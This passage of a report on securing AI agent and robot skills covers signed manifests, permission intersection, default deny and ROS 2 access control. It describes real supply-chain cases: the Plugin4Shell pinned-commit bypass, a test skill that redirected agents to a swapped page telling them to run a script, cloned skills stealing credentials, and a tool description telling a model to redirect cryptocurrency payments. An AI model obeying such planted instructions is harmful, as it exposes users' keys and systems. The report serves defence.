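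NVIDIA is both the publisher and the reviewer, so the scheme doesn't show how well signing works when a store accepts skills from thousands of unknown publishers. The developer also has to remember to run the command that checks the signature. On a robot, this check would need to be part of loading the skill, with no way for the skill or the agent to skip it.

### Plugin4Shell

AI agents that write software can install plugins, which may include skills. To stop a plugin from changing after review, a marketplace can pin it to a commit, a saved snapshot in the version-control system git. Each commit has a 40-character hash. The reviewer reads one snapshot, the marketplace records its hash, and the agent is supposed to run only that snapshot.

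*Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on 17 September 2026, reported that four major coding agents requested the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), a news article about the report, describes how the attack works. Git lets developers give a branch, which is a named line of development, a name that looks exactly like a commit hash. When a branch and a commit share a name, git silently uses the branch. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore name a branch after the pinned hash, fill it with different code and make it the default. Claude Code, Codex and Copilot would install that code and report a successful installation of the pinned version. Gemini CLI fetched the correct commit, but a branch named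 `FETCH_HEAD` could divert the next step, so the correct code never reached the disk.

The last step of the signing procedure, comparing what had arrived with the recorded hash, was missing. According to Constantin, the fix is one line that checks which commit is in the working folder and stops if it doesn't match the pin.

The flaw could also affect plugins that users had installed long before. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) notes that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When the marketplace moved its pin to a newer version, the agent would repeat the faulty download without any action by the user.

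Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their agents, which is good evidence that the flaw was real. Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot when AIR published. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub said its platform blocks branch names that imitate commit hashes, and that the researchers objected that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere. Google decided to retire Gemini CLI without fixing it. AIR built working attacks on all four agents, but it estimated for itself that the flaw affected millions of agents, and it sells a marketplace of vetted add-ons.

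Whether a signed manifest would have helped depends on who controls the repository. In separate research, AIR says it found 925 skills that had been hijacked from their original maintainers and had reached 134,000 agents. AIR is again the only source for these figures. A hijacker who takes over a repository but not the signing key cannot sign replacement files with the original key, so a host that requires that key would refuse them. A publisher who turns malicious, however, can sign the replacement properly, and to catch this the host has to compare the files with the hashes that the store or the operator approved.

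### The AIR test skill

In June 2026 AIR described an experiment in which it had published a skill, `brand-landingpage`, that offered to design a web page using Google's Stitch tool. AIR got the skill accepted into a popular collection and advertised it on Instagram (The Hacker News, 2026). In the skill, AIR instructed the agent to install some software by following the documentation at a web address that looked like Google's but belonged to AIR. The address first led to the genuine documentation. After the skill had spread, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, but it could have done anything the agent was able to do.

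Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, checked the traces on GitHub and found no malicious line in the reviewed file. Its instructions were to treat the linked documentation as "the ground truth", install the software if it was missing, and avoid bothering the user with technicalities. A careful author might write the same instructions for a new tool, and only the address was wrong. The file was still available in the collection in September.

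An audit on skills.sh, a public skill registry, gave the skill *brand-landingpage* (2026) a "Pass" and a risk level of "SAFE" on 2 May 2026. The audit noted that the skill tells the agent to install outside software, but this didn't change the verdict.

This attack got around the hashing of every file because the harmful instructions were never in the package, so a signature on the skill would have remained valid throughout. AIR's count of about 26,000 affected agents is unconfirmed, and The Hacker News points out that AIR was promoting its own skill marketplace at the time. The evidence for the method is stronger, because the security firm Trail of Bits had independently got past several of the same scanners three weeks earlier.

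Many skills depend on outside pages. In a press release, AIR (2026) counted more than 17,800 public add-ons that rely on untrusted external instructions. Sometimes someone other than the publisher changes the page. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found 349 skills citing placeholder web addresses, written in as examples, that now redirected some visitors to scams. Both counts come from security vendors.

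The remedy for fixed material is fairly simple. The publisher can put the documentation in the package, or list the outside file's hash in the manifest so that the host can check the download. The same applies to model weights that a robot skill downloads on first use. Live services are harder because, as Red Hat (2026) explains, the owner of an MCP server can change what it returns without touching the plug-in's repository or triggering a review. A restocking skill that asks a remote server where to grip each bottle might receive good positions for a year before the server starts returning bad ones. The publisher can't hash answers that don't exist yet, so the host has to check the arm's movements as they happen.

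### The cloned skills that turned malicious

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* documents a real campaign with a similar delay. On 2 July 2026, an attacker copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub account with nearly the same name. By 5 July, the copied skills were on skills.sh, still identical to the originals. One already showed 2,264 installs.

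On 11 July the attacker added a setup document to seven places in the repository. The document contained instructions for agents to download a program from the attacker's server and run it, with the usual check on the server's identity switched off. The program collected passwords and keys for cloud services. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks and referred the agent to the setup document only to install Paperclip. That day the family ranked eighth on the registry's trending list.

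The skills in the family had a combined install count of more than 1.7 million by the time they were taken down on 2 August. Zenity, a security vendor, took this figure from the registry's public counters and warns that it doesn't represent unique users. The number of victims is unknown.

The account name, which identified the publisher in place of a key, belonged to an impostor, and nobody compared the new files with the ones that had made the skill popular. Signing alone would have fixed neither problem, because the attacker could have signed the clean and malicious versions with the same key. A user who had the real Paperclip developers' key could have spotted the impostor. A host that recorded the approved hashes could have blocked the change for people who installed the skill before 11 July. Anyone who installed it later would have approved the malicious files from the start, and would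 have needed limits on the skill's ability to run programs or use the network to protect them.

### When an update needs a new grant

Signing lets the host detect an update, but the host still needs a rule for handling it. Orca Security, another vendor, found that a single command updated every installed skill on the platform it tested, so a harmless skill could become malicious at the next update.

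The basic rule is that an update may never widen the grant. If *G* is what the operator has granted and *R* is what the new version requests, the skill may use only what appears in both:

allowed = *G* ∩ *R*

Suppose the operator has granted the restocking skill everything it requested except speed, which is limited to 0.25 metres per second instead of 0.5. Several updates then arrive:

| Version | Change to the request | What the host does |
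|---|---|---|
| 1.1.0 | Lowers the maximum speed to 0.4 m/s | Keeps the grant, including the 0.25 m/s limit |
| 1.2.0 | Asks to drive the wheels | Keeps the old version until the operator decides |
| 1.3.0 | Measures the same box from the arm's base | Asks the operator, because the box has moved |

The host could run version 1.2.0 without access to the wheels, but a skill designed to drive may fail halfway through a job, while the robot is holding a bottle. Keeping the old version is usually safer unless it has a serious flaw. If an update drops a permission, the host should remove that permission from the grant. Otherwise a later version could regain access to the camera, for example, without anyone noticing.

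To compare two versions, the host needs a rule for which direction is stricter in each field. Lowering the maximum speed tightens a limit, but lowering the minimum distance from people loosens one. This is another reason to avoid ambiguous fields like `human_prox: 0.5m`. If the host can't compare two values, it should treat the change as a request for more permission.

An update can also change the code without changing the permissions, as in the gripper example. An operator can require approval for every update by granting permissions only to one exact set of file hashes. The operator can instead trust any version signed with the publisher's key, within the existing limits. This delivers security fixes faster, but also lets a publisher who turns malicious replace the code without approval. Approving and testing each version seems worth the delay for a skill that moves an arm near people,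 but probably not for one that only reads a temperature sensor.

### Old versions and stolen keys

Suppose version 1.0.0 has a bug that makes the gripper open when the camera image freezes, and version 1.0.1 fixes it. The signature on 1.0.0 remains valid, so an attacker who controls the download server can offer the old version as the current one. This is called a rollback attack.

The usual defence against rollback to an older version is for the host to record the highest version it has accepted and refuse anything lower. The version number must be inside the signed manifest, or an attacker could relabel the old package. A newly installed robot has no such record, so the store can also sign a list of current versions with an expiry date. If the robot's clock is right, the expiry date prevents an attacker from reusing an old list indefinitely. If the operator has a good reason to go back,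 such as the new version dropping bottles, the operator can sign an exception for that one version, or the publisher can release the old code again under a higher number.

A stolen private key is worse, because the thief can sign new malicious versions with higher numbers and every check will pass. A host that also requires a store's signature gives the thief another obstacle. The operator's grant still applies, so a thief who holds only the publisher's key can't give the restocking skill access to the wheels. Publishers can reduce the risk by keeping the key in a hardware device away from the computer that builds the software.

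Once a publisher discovers that its signing key was stolen, hosts must revoke the key, meaning they stop accepting it. Revoking a key outright also disables every good skill the publisher signed with it. Hosts could continue to accept packages signed before the theft, but they would need the store's record of when each package arrived, because the thief can put any date in a manifest. If only one version is bad, revoking its hash causes much less disruption.

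Removing a skill from a store does not revoke the copies already installed. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users who had already installed the skills in the Zenity case had to delete them by hand. After JetBrains, which makes programming tools, found malicious plugins in its store, it marked them as broken on its servers, which disables installed copies the next time the user restarts the program. A robot may run for weeks between restarts, so a robot host should check for revocations before each job.

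### A robot that misses the revocation

A robot in a basement storeroom may be offline when someone revokes the key that signed its skill. The robot then has no way to detect the revocation, and the skill's signature still passes verification.

The operator can limit this problem by requiring a recent revocation list, signed by the store and carrying an expiry date. If each list is valid for 24 hours, a robot that downloaded one just before a revocation could keep running the bad skill for almost a day. After that, it would refuse to start the skill without a new list. With a 30-day list, the robot could work offline for a month, but it could also run a revoked skill for nearly that long. Someone can carry a new list to the robot on a memory stick, since the signature lets the robot detect tampering.

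When a signed manifest expires, the host must not cut the power in the middle of a movement. It can let the skill finish its current job, such as placing a bottle, then refuse to start the next one. Revocation is more urgent but still calls for a safe stop such as `brake_and_hold`.

Short expiry times help only after someone has discovered the problem. In the Zenity case, 22 days passed between the malicious change and the removal of the skills. A robot using a list that expires after one day could have run the skill for up to 23 days, nearly all of them before there was anything to revoke. During that time, the only protection would have been the limits in the grant.

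## Refusing whatever is not listed

The limits in a grant protect people only if something checks every command against them and can stop the ones that violate them (premise 3). Computer scientists worked out most of the requirements for such a check in the 1970s, when they were worried about several people sharing one computer.

### Default deny and complete mediation

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles for protecting shared machines. One was to base access decisions "on permission rather than exclusion", which engineers now usually call default deny.

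Saltzer and Schroeder expected a mistake in a list of permissions to show up quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of exclusions can go unnoticed in normal use. If the shop's operator lists what is forbidden, such as the wheels and the network, everything else is allowed. When a technician fits a suction cup to the arm and nobody updates the list, every skill can use the suction cup, and it may take an accident for anyone to find out. If the operator lists what is permitted instead, the same lapse leaves the suction cup idle, and the operator finds out the first time a skill needs it. Saltzer and Schroeder had files in mind, and refusing access to a file rarely hurts anyone, but refusing a command to an arm that is already holding something can.

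A second principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object, during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. A robot whose motors accept commands for ten seconds before the checking software has loaded breaks this rule each time it starts. Complete mediation also requires a reliable way to identify who sent each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of saving time by reusing the results of earlier checks. If the host recorded at 8 a.m. that the restocking skill may move at 0.5 metres per second, and the operator lowers the limit when the shop opens at 9, the host must discard the earlier result.

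The component that does the checking already had a name. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, described a "reference monitor" that compares every attempt to use a program, file or device with a list of what each user may do. Anderson set three requirements for a working version:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It always runs.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

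One Honeywell computer of the time did not meet the second requirement. Its hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended this check while doing work on a program's behalf. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor didn't help, because the operating system had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

Anderson also concluded that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. In OpenRAL, the navigation software sends velocities to the wheels without going through the safety supervisor. By Anderson's rule, that software would need protection and testing as thorough as the supervisor's.

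### The strictest of three limits

An update may use only what appears in both the operator's grant and the new version's request. On a robot the host should also take account of the machine's own limits. If *R* is what the skill requests, *G* what the operator grants and *D* what the device allows, then

effective permission = *R* ∩ *G* ∩ *D*

For a maximum speed, this means taking the lowest of the three numbers. The restocking skill requests 0.5 metres per second, the operator grants 0.25 and the arm can manage 1.5, so

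*v*max = min(0.5, 0.25, 1.5) = 0.25 m/s

The other permissions work the same way. In this table the robot's reach is an invented figure for a fairly short arm:

| | Skill requests | Operator grants | Robot allows | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper speed | 0.5 m/s | 0.25 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| Forward range | 0.30–0.90 m | 0.30–0.90 m | Up to 0.80 m | 0.30–0.80 m |
| Front camera | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
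| Wheels | No | No | Yes | Refused |

If the skill sends the gripper to a point inside the box at 0.2 metres per second, the host allows the command. At 0.4 metres per second, the host refuses it, even though the publisher requested a higher limit and the arm can easily move that fast. The host refuses a command to drive forward at any speed, because the grant has no entry for the wheels.

Standard Bots uses a similar rule for speed on its RO1 robot arm, which has limits at several levels and always applies the lowest. For minimum values, such as distance from people, the highest should apply instead.

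The device's limits, *D*, are included because a manufacturer may rate an arm for a lower speed than its motors can reach. A skill written for a faster robot might request 2 metres per second, and an operator in a hurry might approve it. *D* would then be the only limit keeping the arm within its rated speed.

The three sets can also have no overlap. If the operator's box lies to the robot's left and the skill's box to its right, the host will refuse every movement. The host can detect this at installation, which is much better than discovering it when the robot has work to do.

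### Rejecting a command or reducing it

When the skill sends a command to move at 0.4 metres per second and the limit is 0.25, the host can reject the command or clamp it, which means reducing the speed to 0.25 and letting the command through.

Clamping usually works if the command gives a destination. A gripper with 0.4 metres to travel arrives after 1.6 seconds instead of 1, ignoring acceleration. But some skills send velocities and rely on timing to cover the right distance. If a skill moves the gripper at 0.4 metres per second for one second and then opens it, clamping the speed would make the gripper let go of the bottle 15 centimetres short of the shelf.

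When a command would move the gripper in two directions at once and exceed the speed limit, the host has to multiply both velocities by the same factor to respect the limit and keep the direction. Suppose the limit is 0.25 metres per second and the command is 0.4 forward and 0.2 to the left. The correct factor is 0.25/√(0.4² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.56. If the host instead caps each number at 0.25 separately, the command becomes 0.25 forward and 0.2 left. The gripper then heads about 39° off straight ahead instead of 27°, and its speed is √(0.25² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.32 metres per second, which is still over the limit.

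Clamping a position is worse because it sends the robot to a spot that nobody chose. If the skill tries to place a bottle 1.1 metres ahead and the box ends at 0.9, the clamped command takes the bottle to 0.9 metres.

Rejection avoids these problems, and people notice it, as Saltzer and Schroeder said of refusals. It also causes delay. When ROSClaw rejects a command that exceeds its limits, the model needs a second or more to replan. Rejection still seems the better default. A host could adjust the speed of a movement to a fixed destination instead of rejecting the command, if it tells the skill about the change.

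Shovan (2026), in *Governed Action Protocol (GAP)*, also chose rejection. GAP is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. One person at the company SynOI wrote it, the IETF has not adopted it, and it expires on 1 January 2027. The draft covers software agents as well as door locks, industrial valves and infusion pumps.

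In GAP, a device or program first declares what it can do, but this declaration permits nothing. The operator then grants a particular agent some of those powers, with limits. A gateway checks each command against the grant and issues a receipt for every decision, including refusals. GAP's declaration is closer to a description of the device than to a skill's request, so an operator would still need the publisher's manifest to know what a skill requests.

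Two of GAP's rules cover cases that a simple comparison misses. One requires the gateway to refuse a command that doesn't specify a speed if the grant limits speed. Otherwise, a skill could omit the speed and run the motor at its default.

GAP's other rule rejects negative values. Without it, a robot limited to 0.25 metres per second could reverse at a metre per second, because −1.0 is lower than 0.25. But the rule applies only to capabilities whose declaration marks them as physically dangerous, and that mark is optional. The rule would also stop a robot from backing away slowly. Comparing the absolute value with the limit would be simpler, and would block fast reversing while allowing slow reversing.

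Shovan also lets an agent pass part of its grant to another agent, but only with the same limits or tighter ones. By default, an agent cannot pass on physically dangerous capabilities at all. Another draft submitted to the IETF, *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)*, also prevents delegation from widening a permission.

### When the permissions field is missing

A host also needs a rule for a manifest that says nothing about permissions. UAAPS's *Security Considerations*, part of a specification for packaging agent skills and other add-ons, makes the `permissions` field optional, with these results:

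| The package contains | What the host must do |
|---|---|
| No `permissions` field | Apply its own defaults, whatever they are |
| An empty `permissions` field | Deny everything |
| A `permissions` field that lists only files | Allow those files, deny the network and the shell |

The last two rows are default deny, but the first is not, because the specification doesn't require the host to enforce anything in particular. On a typical agent platform, a skill can do whatever the local user can. A publisher who leaves the field out may therefore get far more access than one who fills it in honestly, so an attacker would leave it out.

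In the sample output, the UAAPS installer warns that the package declares no permissions and then reports a successful installation. The specification forbids these warnings from blocking an installation. One plausible reason is that many existing packages declare no permissions and would stop working under a stricter rule.

The gap also affects other packages. Under UAAPS, the package the user installs sets the maximum permissions for every package it depends on. In the specification's example, the main package may read only its source folder, so under the intersection rule a dependency that asks to read everything gets only that folder. (The main package can make explicit exceptions, such as letting one dependency run a named program.) But if the main package has no permissions field, the limits its dependencies declare become advisory. For example, a restocking skill might use a grasping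 library whose developers wrote careful limits, and omitting that field from the skill's manifest would leave them unenforced. Moreover, a publisher sets the maximum, rather than the operator standing next to the robot.

On a robot, the host should treat a missing list as an empty one. The skill could then load but not move anything until the publisher added a list and the operator approved it. Some harmless old skills would stop working, which seems acceptable when the alternative is unlimited access to a motor.

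Missing numbers are easier to overlook. Suppose a manifest requests `arm.move` but gives no maximum speed. The formula then has no *v* for the skill, and the operator's limit of 0.25 still applies. If the operator also forgot to set a speed, the arm may move at 1.5 metres per second. Unlike a missing capability, which denies access, a missing limit adds no restriction. The manifest format can prevent this by requiring a maximum speed and a working area for every request to move an arm, and the host can refuse manifests that lack them.

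A host may also be unable to enforce something the manifest does list. UAAPS requires such a host to warn the user during installation. If a gripper can't measure force, refusing the skill would be safer than installing it with a 40-newton limit that nothing checks.

### AgentBound: default deny for MCP servers

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents and evaluates a complete system of this kind for MCP servers. The tests involved no motors, but they provide unusually detailed evidence on whether default deny is practical for AI agents.

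To build a vocabulary of capabilities, the researchers first collected 16 uses of AI agents from 11 papers, broke each into technical actions and matched these to the nearest Android permissions. They compared the result with the macOS permission system, dropped entries that only make sense on a phone, merged others and added desktop capabilities such as using the clipboard. The final list has 18 capabilities, including reading files, running commands, connecting to the network and using the camera. The 16 uses included manufacturing and robotics. Matching these two to Android produced permissions for Bluetooth, location, the camera, the microphone and the internet, but none for movement, because phones can't move on their own.

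A server's manifest lists the general capabilities it requests, such as reading files. When the server runs, the user approves specific ones, such as reading a particular folder. If the agent asks for something outside the manifest, the host aborts. The server runs in a container, an isolated environment that starts with no privileges. The host attaches only the approved folders, and a firewall blocks every network address except the approved ones. Developers don't have to change their servers.

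The host closes the network only after it installs the server's package inside the container, because installation requires downloads. Installers can run code that comes with the package, so a malicious package might have a few seconds of open network access. This is a weak spot because Saltzer and Schroeder's rule also covers initialisation.

#### Writing the manifests

Writing manifests by hand would be a lot of work for thousands of developers, so Bühler and colleagues had language models draft them from each server's code and documentation. Drafting manifests for 296 popular servers cost about $99 in total. They sent the drafts for 96 servers to the developers, and 74% never replied. Seventeen accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The headline accuracy of 80.9% is therefore based on only the 21 who reached a decision. Even if those 21 were typical,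 a 95% confidence interval would run from about 60% to 92%, and developers who answer such messages may well differ from those who don't.

The team also wrote manifests by hand for 48 of the servers and compared them with the generated ones. They reported 96.5% agreement, with matches on 787 of 816 yes-or-no entries. Counting by entry makes agreement look high, because most servers need only a few capabilities and "no" is the easy answer for the rest. Of the 48 generated manifests, 28 were identical to the handwritten ones.

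In 23 of the 29 mismatches, the generated manifest left out something that the human had included. This is the better kind of error because, under default deny, the server would fail visibly when it needed the missing capability. In the other six, the generated manifest allowed something that the human had not included, and those errors could go unnoticed for years.

#### Attacks stopped and missed

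Bühler and colleagues first wrote a malicious server to steal a private login key. With no restrictions, it succeeded. When they blocked the network, the server could read the key but not send it anywhere, and when they also blocked file access, it couldn't read the key.

In the next test, AgentBound stopped eight of 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections and missed five. The remaining server combined several attacks, only some of which AgentBound could stop.

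| Attack | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A maps server switches to an attacker's address | Stopped | The firewall allows only the real map service |
| A weather server does the same | Stopped | The new address is not on the list |
| A time server's description tells the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments | Missed | The payment tool was permitted |
| An attacker slips commands into a server's database query | Missed | The server needs its database |

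In both missed cases shown here, the attack used access that the server or another tool legitimately had. No list of permissions can solve that problem by itself. During testing, the team wrote the manifests for ten of the 14 servers by hand, with the attack code available. An ordinary user approving a stranger's manifest would probably do worse.

#### The cost, and the trouble with devices

Running a server in a container added roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to its start-up time. After that, the average operation took 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on a Linux machine. That delay would hardly affect a robot that receives 20 commands a second, because it has 50 milliseconds between them. A motor controller that runs 1,000 times a second has one millisecond per cycle, so a check of that length would have to happen outside the fastest loop. The per-operation figures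 are also averages for tasks such as reading files and fetching web pages, and for a motor the slowest check matters more than the average one.

The more serious obstacle is how containers handle hardware. To let a server use a camera, the host attaches the device to the container, which Bühler and colleagues acknowledge gives "all-or-nothing" access. Many hobby robot arms connect to a computer through a serial port, which Linux treats as a device file. A skill needs the port to move the arm, but once it has access, it can send the motors any command they accept, and the container can't limit the gripper to 0.25 metres per second.

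Containers also make it hard to meet Anderson's requirement that the enforcement mechanism be small enough to test. AgentBound relies on Docker, a common container system, and on isolation features of the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code. Its developers acknowledge that a flaw in Docker could let an attacker escape the container.

One suggestion for finer control over devices is a separate trusted program that decides which requests to allow. On a robot, that program would need to have exclusive access to the serial port and pass on only the requests covered by each skill's granted permissions.

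### ROBOT.md and its gateway

The open-source project OpenCastor has been developing such a program and a file format called ROBOT.md. The evidence so far comes from its own developers.

ROBOT.md is a text file in which an owner describes a robot. *ROBOT.md Format Specification* (craigm26, 2026) lists fields for the robot's joints, motor drivers, emergency stop, maximum speed and payload, and capabilities. The file describes the robot rather than a skill, so its numbers would supply *D* in the intersection.

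An AI model that reads the file "is expected to" refuse any capability not on the list, but the file cannot force it to. The model can misread the list or follow a skill that tells it to ignore the list, and the skill's own scripts may never open the file. ROBOT.md's *Wire any robot to Claude* states that "Declaration is not enforcement" and makes no safety claim for a robot that lacks the developers' gateway or another program with the gateway built in.

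The gateway, OpenCastor's *robot-md-gateway*, receives signed requests and is meant to check each one before anything reaches the motors. It verifies the signature on the robot's ROBOT.md file, then checks whether the sender has a high enough access level, and then whether the requested tool is on the operator's list, refusing unknown tools. The developers also planned checks for human approval, for old requests sent again, and for an active emergency stop. RCAN, the messaging protocol behind the gateway, puts the motor driver at the end of its own sequence of checks, so a command reaches the driver only after passing them all.

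The README's list of checks does not include comparing a requested speed with the maximum in ROBOT.md. The project's walkthrough says the gateway validates every command against the file, and this validation might cover speed. An operator who needs the arm to stay below 0.25 metres per second would have to test whether the gateway enforces that limit.

#### Is the gateway the only way to the motors?

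Refusing unlisted actions works only if skills have no other route to the device. OpenCastor's README says that if the robot can move without the gateway, "you have a hint". That README, for version 0.3.0a1, lists blocking direct device access as a planned feature. A later case study from ROBOT.md, marked provisional, claims certificates for blocking such access and for controlled movement, both on one hobby arm.

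*Driving a Real Robot from a Terminal* (Merry, 2026) describes tests on an arm of the same model with six motors, a camera and a Raspberry Pi (a small, cheap computer). Merry first drove the arm with no gateway, using about a hundred lines of Python that communicated directly with the serial port and replayed a movement taught by hand. The arm approached a LEGO brick, closed its gripper, lifted, and swung towards a bowl, but the brick ended up beside the bowl.

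Merry then switched to signed requests through the gateway. The gateway correctly accepted a valid request to read the joint angles and correctly refused three others: one with a field altered after signing, one signed with an unknown key, and one made when the ROBOT.md file had no signature. But reading joint angles doesn't move the robot, and Merry didn't send a movement command through the gateway. The report also doesn't describe running the hundred lines of Python again with the gateway in place to see whether they still worked, which would have been the most informative test of premise 3.

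The operator's signature on the valid request showed that it came from someone authorised to make it, but the gateway could not use the signature to identify which of five installed skills had initiated the request.

On Linux, whether the Python would still work depends on which accounts can open the serial port. The installer creates a separate user account for the gateway and includes the setting `DeviceAllow=/dev/ttyACM0 rw`, which lets the gateway read from and write to the port. This setting restricts only the gateway. To keep skills out, the operator must ensure that only the gateway's account can open the port and that skills run under a different account without administrator rights. Many Linux systems let every member of a particular group use serial ports, and hobbyists often add their own account to that group so that their robot will work. A skill running under that account could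 send commands directly to the motors.

There may be other ways to control the device. On a ROS 2 robot without access control, a skill could drive the wheels by publishing on /cmd_vel. Some motor controllers accept commands over Wi-Fi as well as by cable, and anyone in the room can plug a laptop into them.

An operator can check for the most obvious gap in a few minutes. The operator clears the area around the robot, stops the gateway, and tries to move the arm from the account that runs the skills. If the arm moves, premise 3 is false for that robot, however good the manifest is. If it stays still, the operator has ruled out one route. Anderson made the same point about "tiger teams", which tested the security of commercial computer systems. They could reveal flaws, but a failed attempt to break in would not have shown that a system was secure.

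## Signed permissions in ROS 2, the common robot software

ROS 2 comes closer to a signed manifest than any other established robot software. It already has signed permissions files and a form of default deny. An operator who turns these features on can stop unauthorised nodes from publishing on /cmd_vel.

The features come from the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a standard for sending messages between programs without a central server. ROS 2 uses DDS by default to carry its topics, services and actions. The developers chose DDS partly for its built-in security standard, DDS Security, according to *Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022). The ROS 2 tools for setting up DDS Security are called SROS2. An earlier project, SROS, added security to the first version of ROS but was difficult to maintain.

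### Certificates, permissions and enclaves

DDS calls each program's connection to the network a participant. *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration* (Fazzari, 2019) explains that each participant has a certificate that ties its public key to a name, much like a website's certificate. An identity authority signs these certificates, and a permissions authority signs two files. The governance file sets rules for the whole network, such as whether to admit participants without certificates and whether to encrypt messages. The permissions file lists what one participant may do. Both authorities can simply be keys that the operator creates with SROS2.

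A set of these files is called an enclave, and ROS 2's documentation lists six:

| File | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `identity_ca.cert.pem` | Verifies other participants' certificates |
| `cert.pem` | Certifies this participant's name and public key |
| `key.pem` | Holds this participant's private key |
| `permissions_ca.cert.pem` | Verifies the signatures on the next two files |
| `governance.p7s` | Sets the rules for the whole network |
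| `permissions.p7s` | Lists what this participant may do |

Operators often use one certificate for both the identity and permissions authorities, which lets anyone who steals its private key issue both identities and permissions. White and Arguedas (2020), in *ROS 2 Security Enclaves*, advise removing the authorities' private keys before copying the files to a robot. A skill that could read the permissions authority's key could sign a permissions file that allows it to do everything.

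The operator signs the permissions file to grant permissions, but the publisher has no file for requesting them. In *ROS 2 Access Control Policies*, White and Fazzari (2019) suggested that nodes could come with a manifest of the permissions they need, because no tool can reliably work these out from source code in every case. A skill's manifest could serve as the publisher's request.

The permissions file also contains a participant's name but no hash of its program. If an update replaces the restocking skill's code and the host starts it in the same enclave, the new code gets all the old code's permissions. The host therefore has to check the skill's files before loading them.

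### How ROS 2 decides a request

This shortened permissions file is for the restocking skill's own node. The topic names are invented, apart from the prefix `rt/`, which ROS 2 adds to topics in DDS. A working file would also need entries for discovery and parameters.

```xml
<grant name="/skills/restock">
  <subject_name>CN=/skills/restock</subject_name>
  <validity>
    <not_before>2026-12-01T00:00:00</not_before>
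    <not_after>2026-12-31T00:00:00</not_after>
  </validity>
  <allow_rule>
    <domains><id>0</id></domains>
    <publish><topics>
      <topic>rt/arm/target</topic>
      <topic>rt/gripper/command</topic>
    </topics></publish>
    <subscribe><topics>
      <topic>rt/front_camera/image</topic>
    </topics></subscribe>
  </allow_rule>
  <default>DENY</default>
</grant>
```

White, Caiazza and colleagues (2019), in *Network Reconnaissance and Vulnerability Excavation of Secure DDS Systems*, set out the decision procedure from the standard. For each request, it works as follows:

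1. Find a grant whose subject name matches the participant and whose validity dates include the present. If there is none, return an error.
2. Go through that grant's rules in order. A rule matches if it covers the domain (a numbered group of participants), the type of action and the topic.
3. Return the verdict of the first matching rule, allow or deny, and ignore the rest.
4. If no rule matches, return the default.

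Suppose the skill requests permission to publish on `rt/cmd_vel` in domain 0 on 5 December 2026. The name and date match the grant. The only rule covers domain 0, but its publish list doesn't include `rt/cmd_vel`, so the default applies and the result is DENY. If the skill requests permission to publish on `rt/arm/target` instead, the rule matches and the result is ALLOW. In January 2027 both requests would return an error.

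The first rule that matches applies, so the order of the rules matters. If a rule that allows `rt/*` comes before one that denies `rt/cmd_vel`, the skill is allowed to drive the robot. White and Fazzari's policy format, which SROS2 converts into permissions files, avoids this problem by sorting the denials first. An operator who edits the XML by hand has to get the order right. The default can also be ALLOW, in which case the file serves as a list of exclusions.

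When two participants connect, each checks the other's permissions, so the wheel driver can refuse the restocking skill even if someone has altered the skill's copy of the ROS 2 software to skip the check. The skill also can't forge a permissions file that gives it more access, because it lacks the permissions authority's signing key.

The official ROS 2 tutorial *Setting access controls* includes a simple test of whether ROS 2 blocks a node that lacks permission. Its sample file lets a demonstration node publish on a topic called `chatter`. When the user starts the same node with its output redirected to `not_chatter`, the node fails to launch. After clearing the area around the robot, an operator could run the same test with a skill and `/cmd_vel`.

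### Permission to drive at any speed

If the operator also installs the person-following skill and lets it publish on /cmd_vel, the skill may command a speed of either 0.2 or 2 metres per second, because the decision procedure checks the topic's name but not the message's contents. ROS 2 permissions cover topics, services and actions but not numeric values, so they can't express the most important limits in the restocking manifest (premise 1).

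The permissions can still help another program enforce a speed limit. The operator could let the skill publish only on a separate topic, such as `/skills/follow/cmd_vel`. A small limiter program would read that topic, check the speed and pass acceptable commands on to `/cmd_vel`, where only the limiter may publish. ROS 2 would then prevent the skill from bypassing the limiter.

Each skill should have its own topic in this arrangement. Xia, Gao and Shi, in *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems*, point out that a subscriber cannot tell which publisher sent a message. If five skills shared one topic, the limiter could not apply a different limit to each. If permissions let only one skill publish on each topic, the topic's name identifies the sender.

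A topic's permissions also don't carry over when a node republishes its data on another topic. Xia and colleagues found an example in Autoware, open-source software for self-driving cars, where a node with access to a restricted topic of diagnostic data republished much of it on a topic any node could read. In the shop, refusing a skill access to the camera's topic would achieve little if another node published the same pictures on a topic the skill could read.

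### Policies made by watching a robot

Even a modest robot has dozens of topics, so writing permissions for them by hand is tedious. SROS2 can draft a policy from a running system instead. In *SROS2*, Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues (2022) tried this on a small wheeled robot with standard navigation software. They describe starting the robot without access control on a protected network while the tool records which topics each node uses.

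The tool takes a snapshot, so it can easily miss brief events such as a service call. The developers therefore restart the robot with access control on, collect the refusals from the log and use them to refine the policy. They repeat this until everything works.

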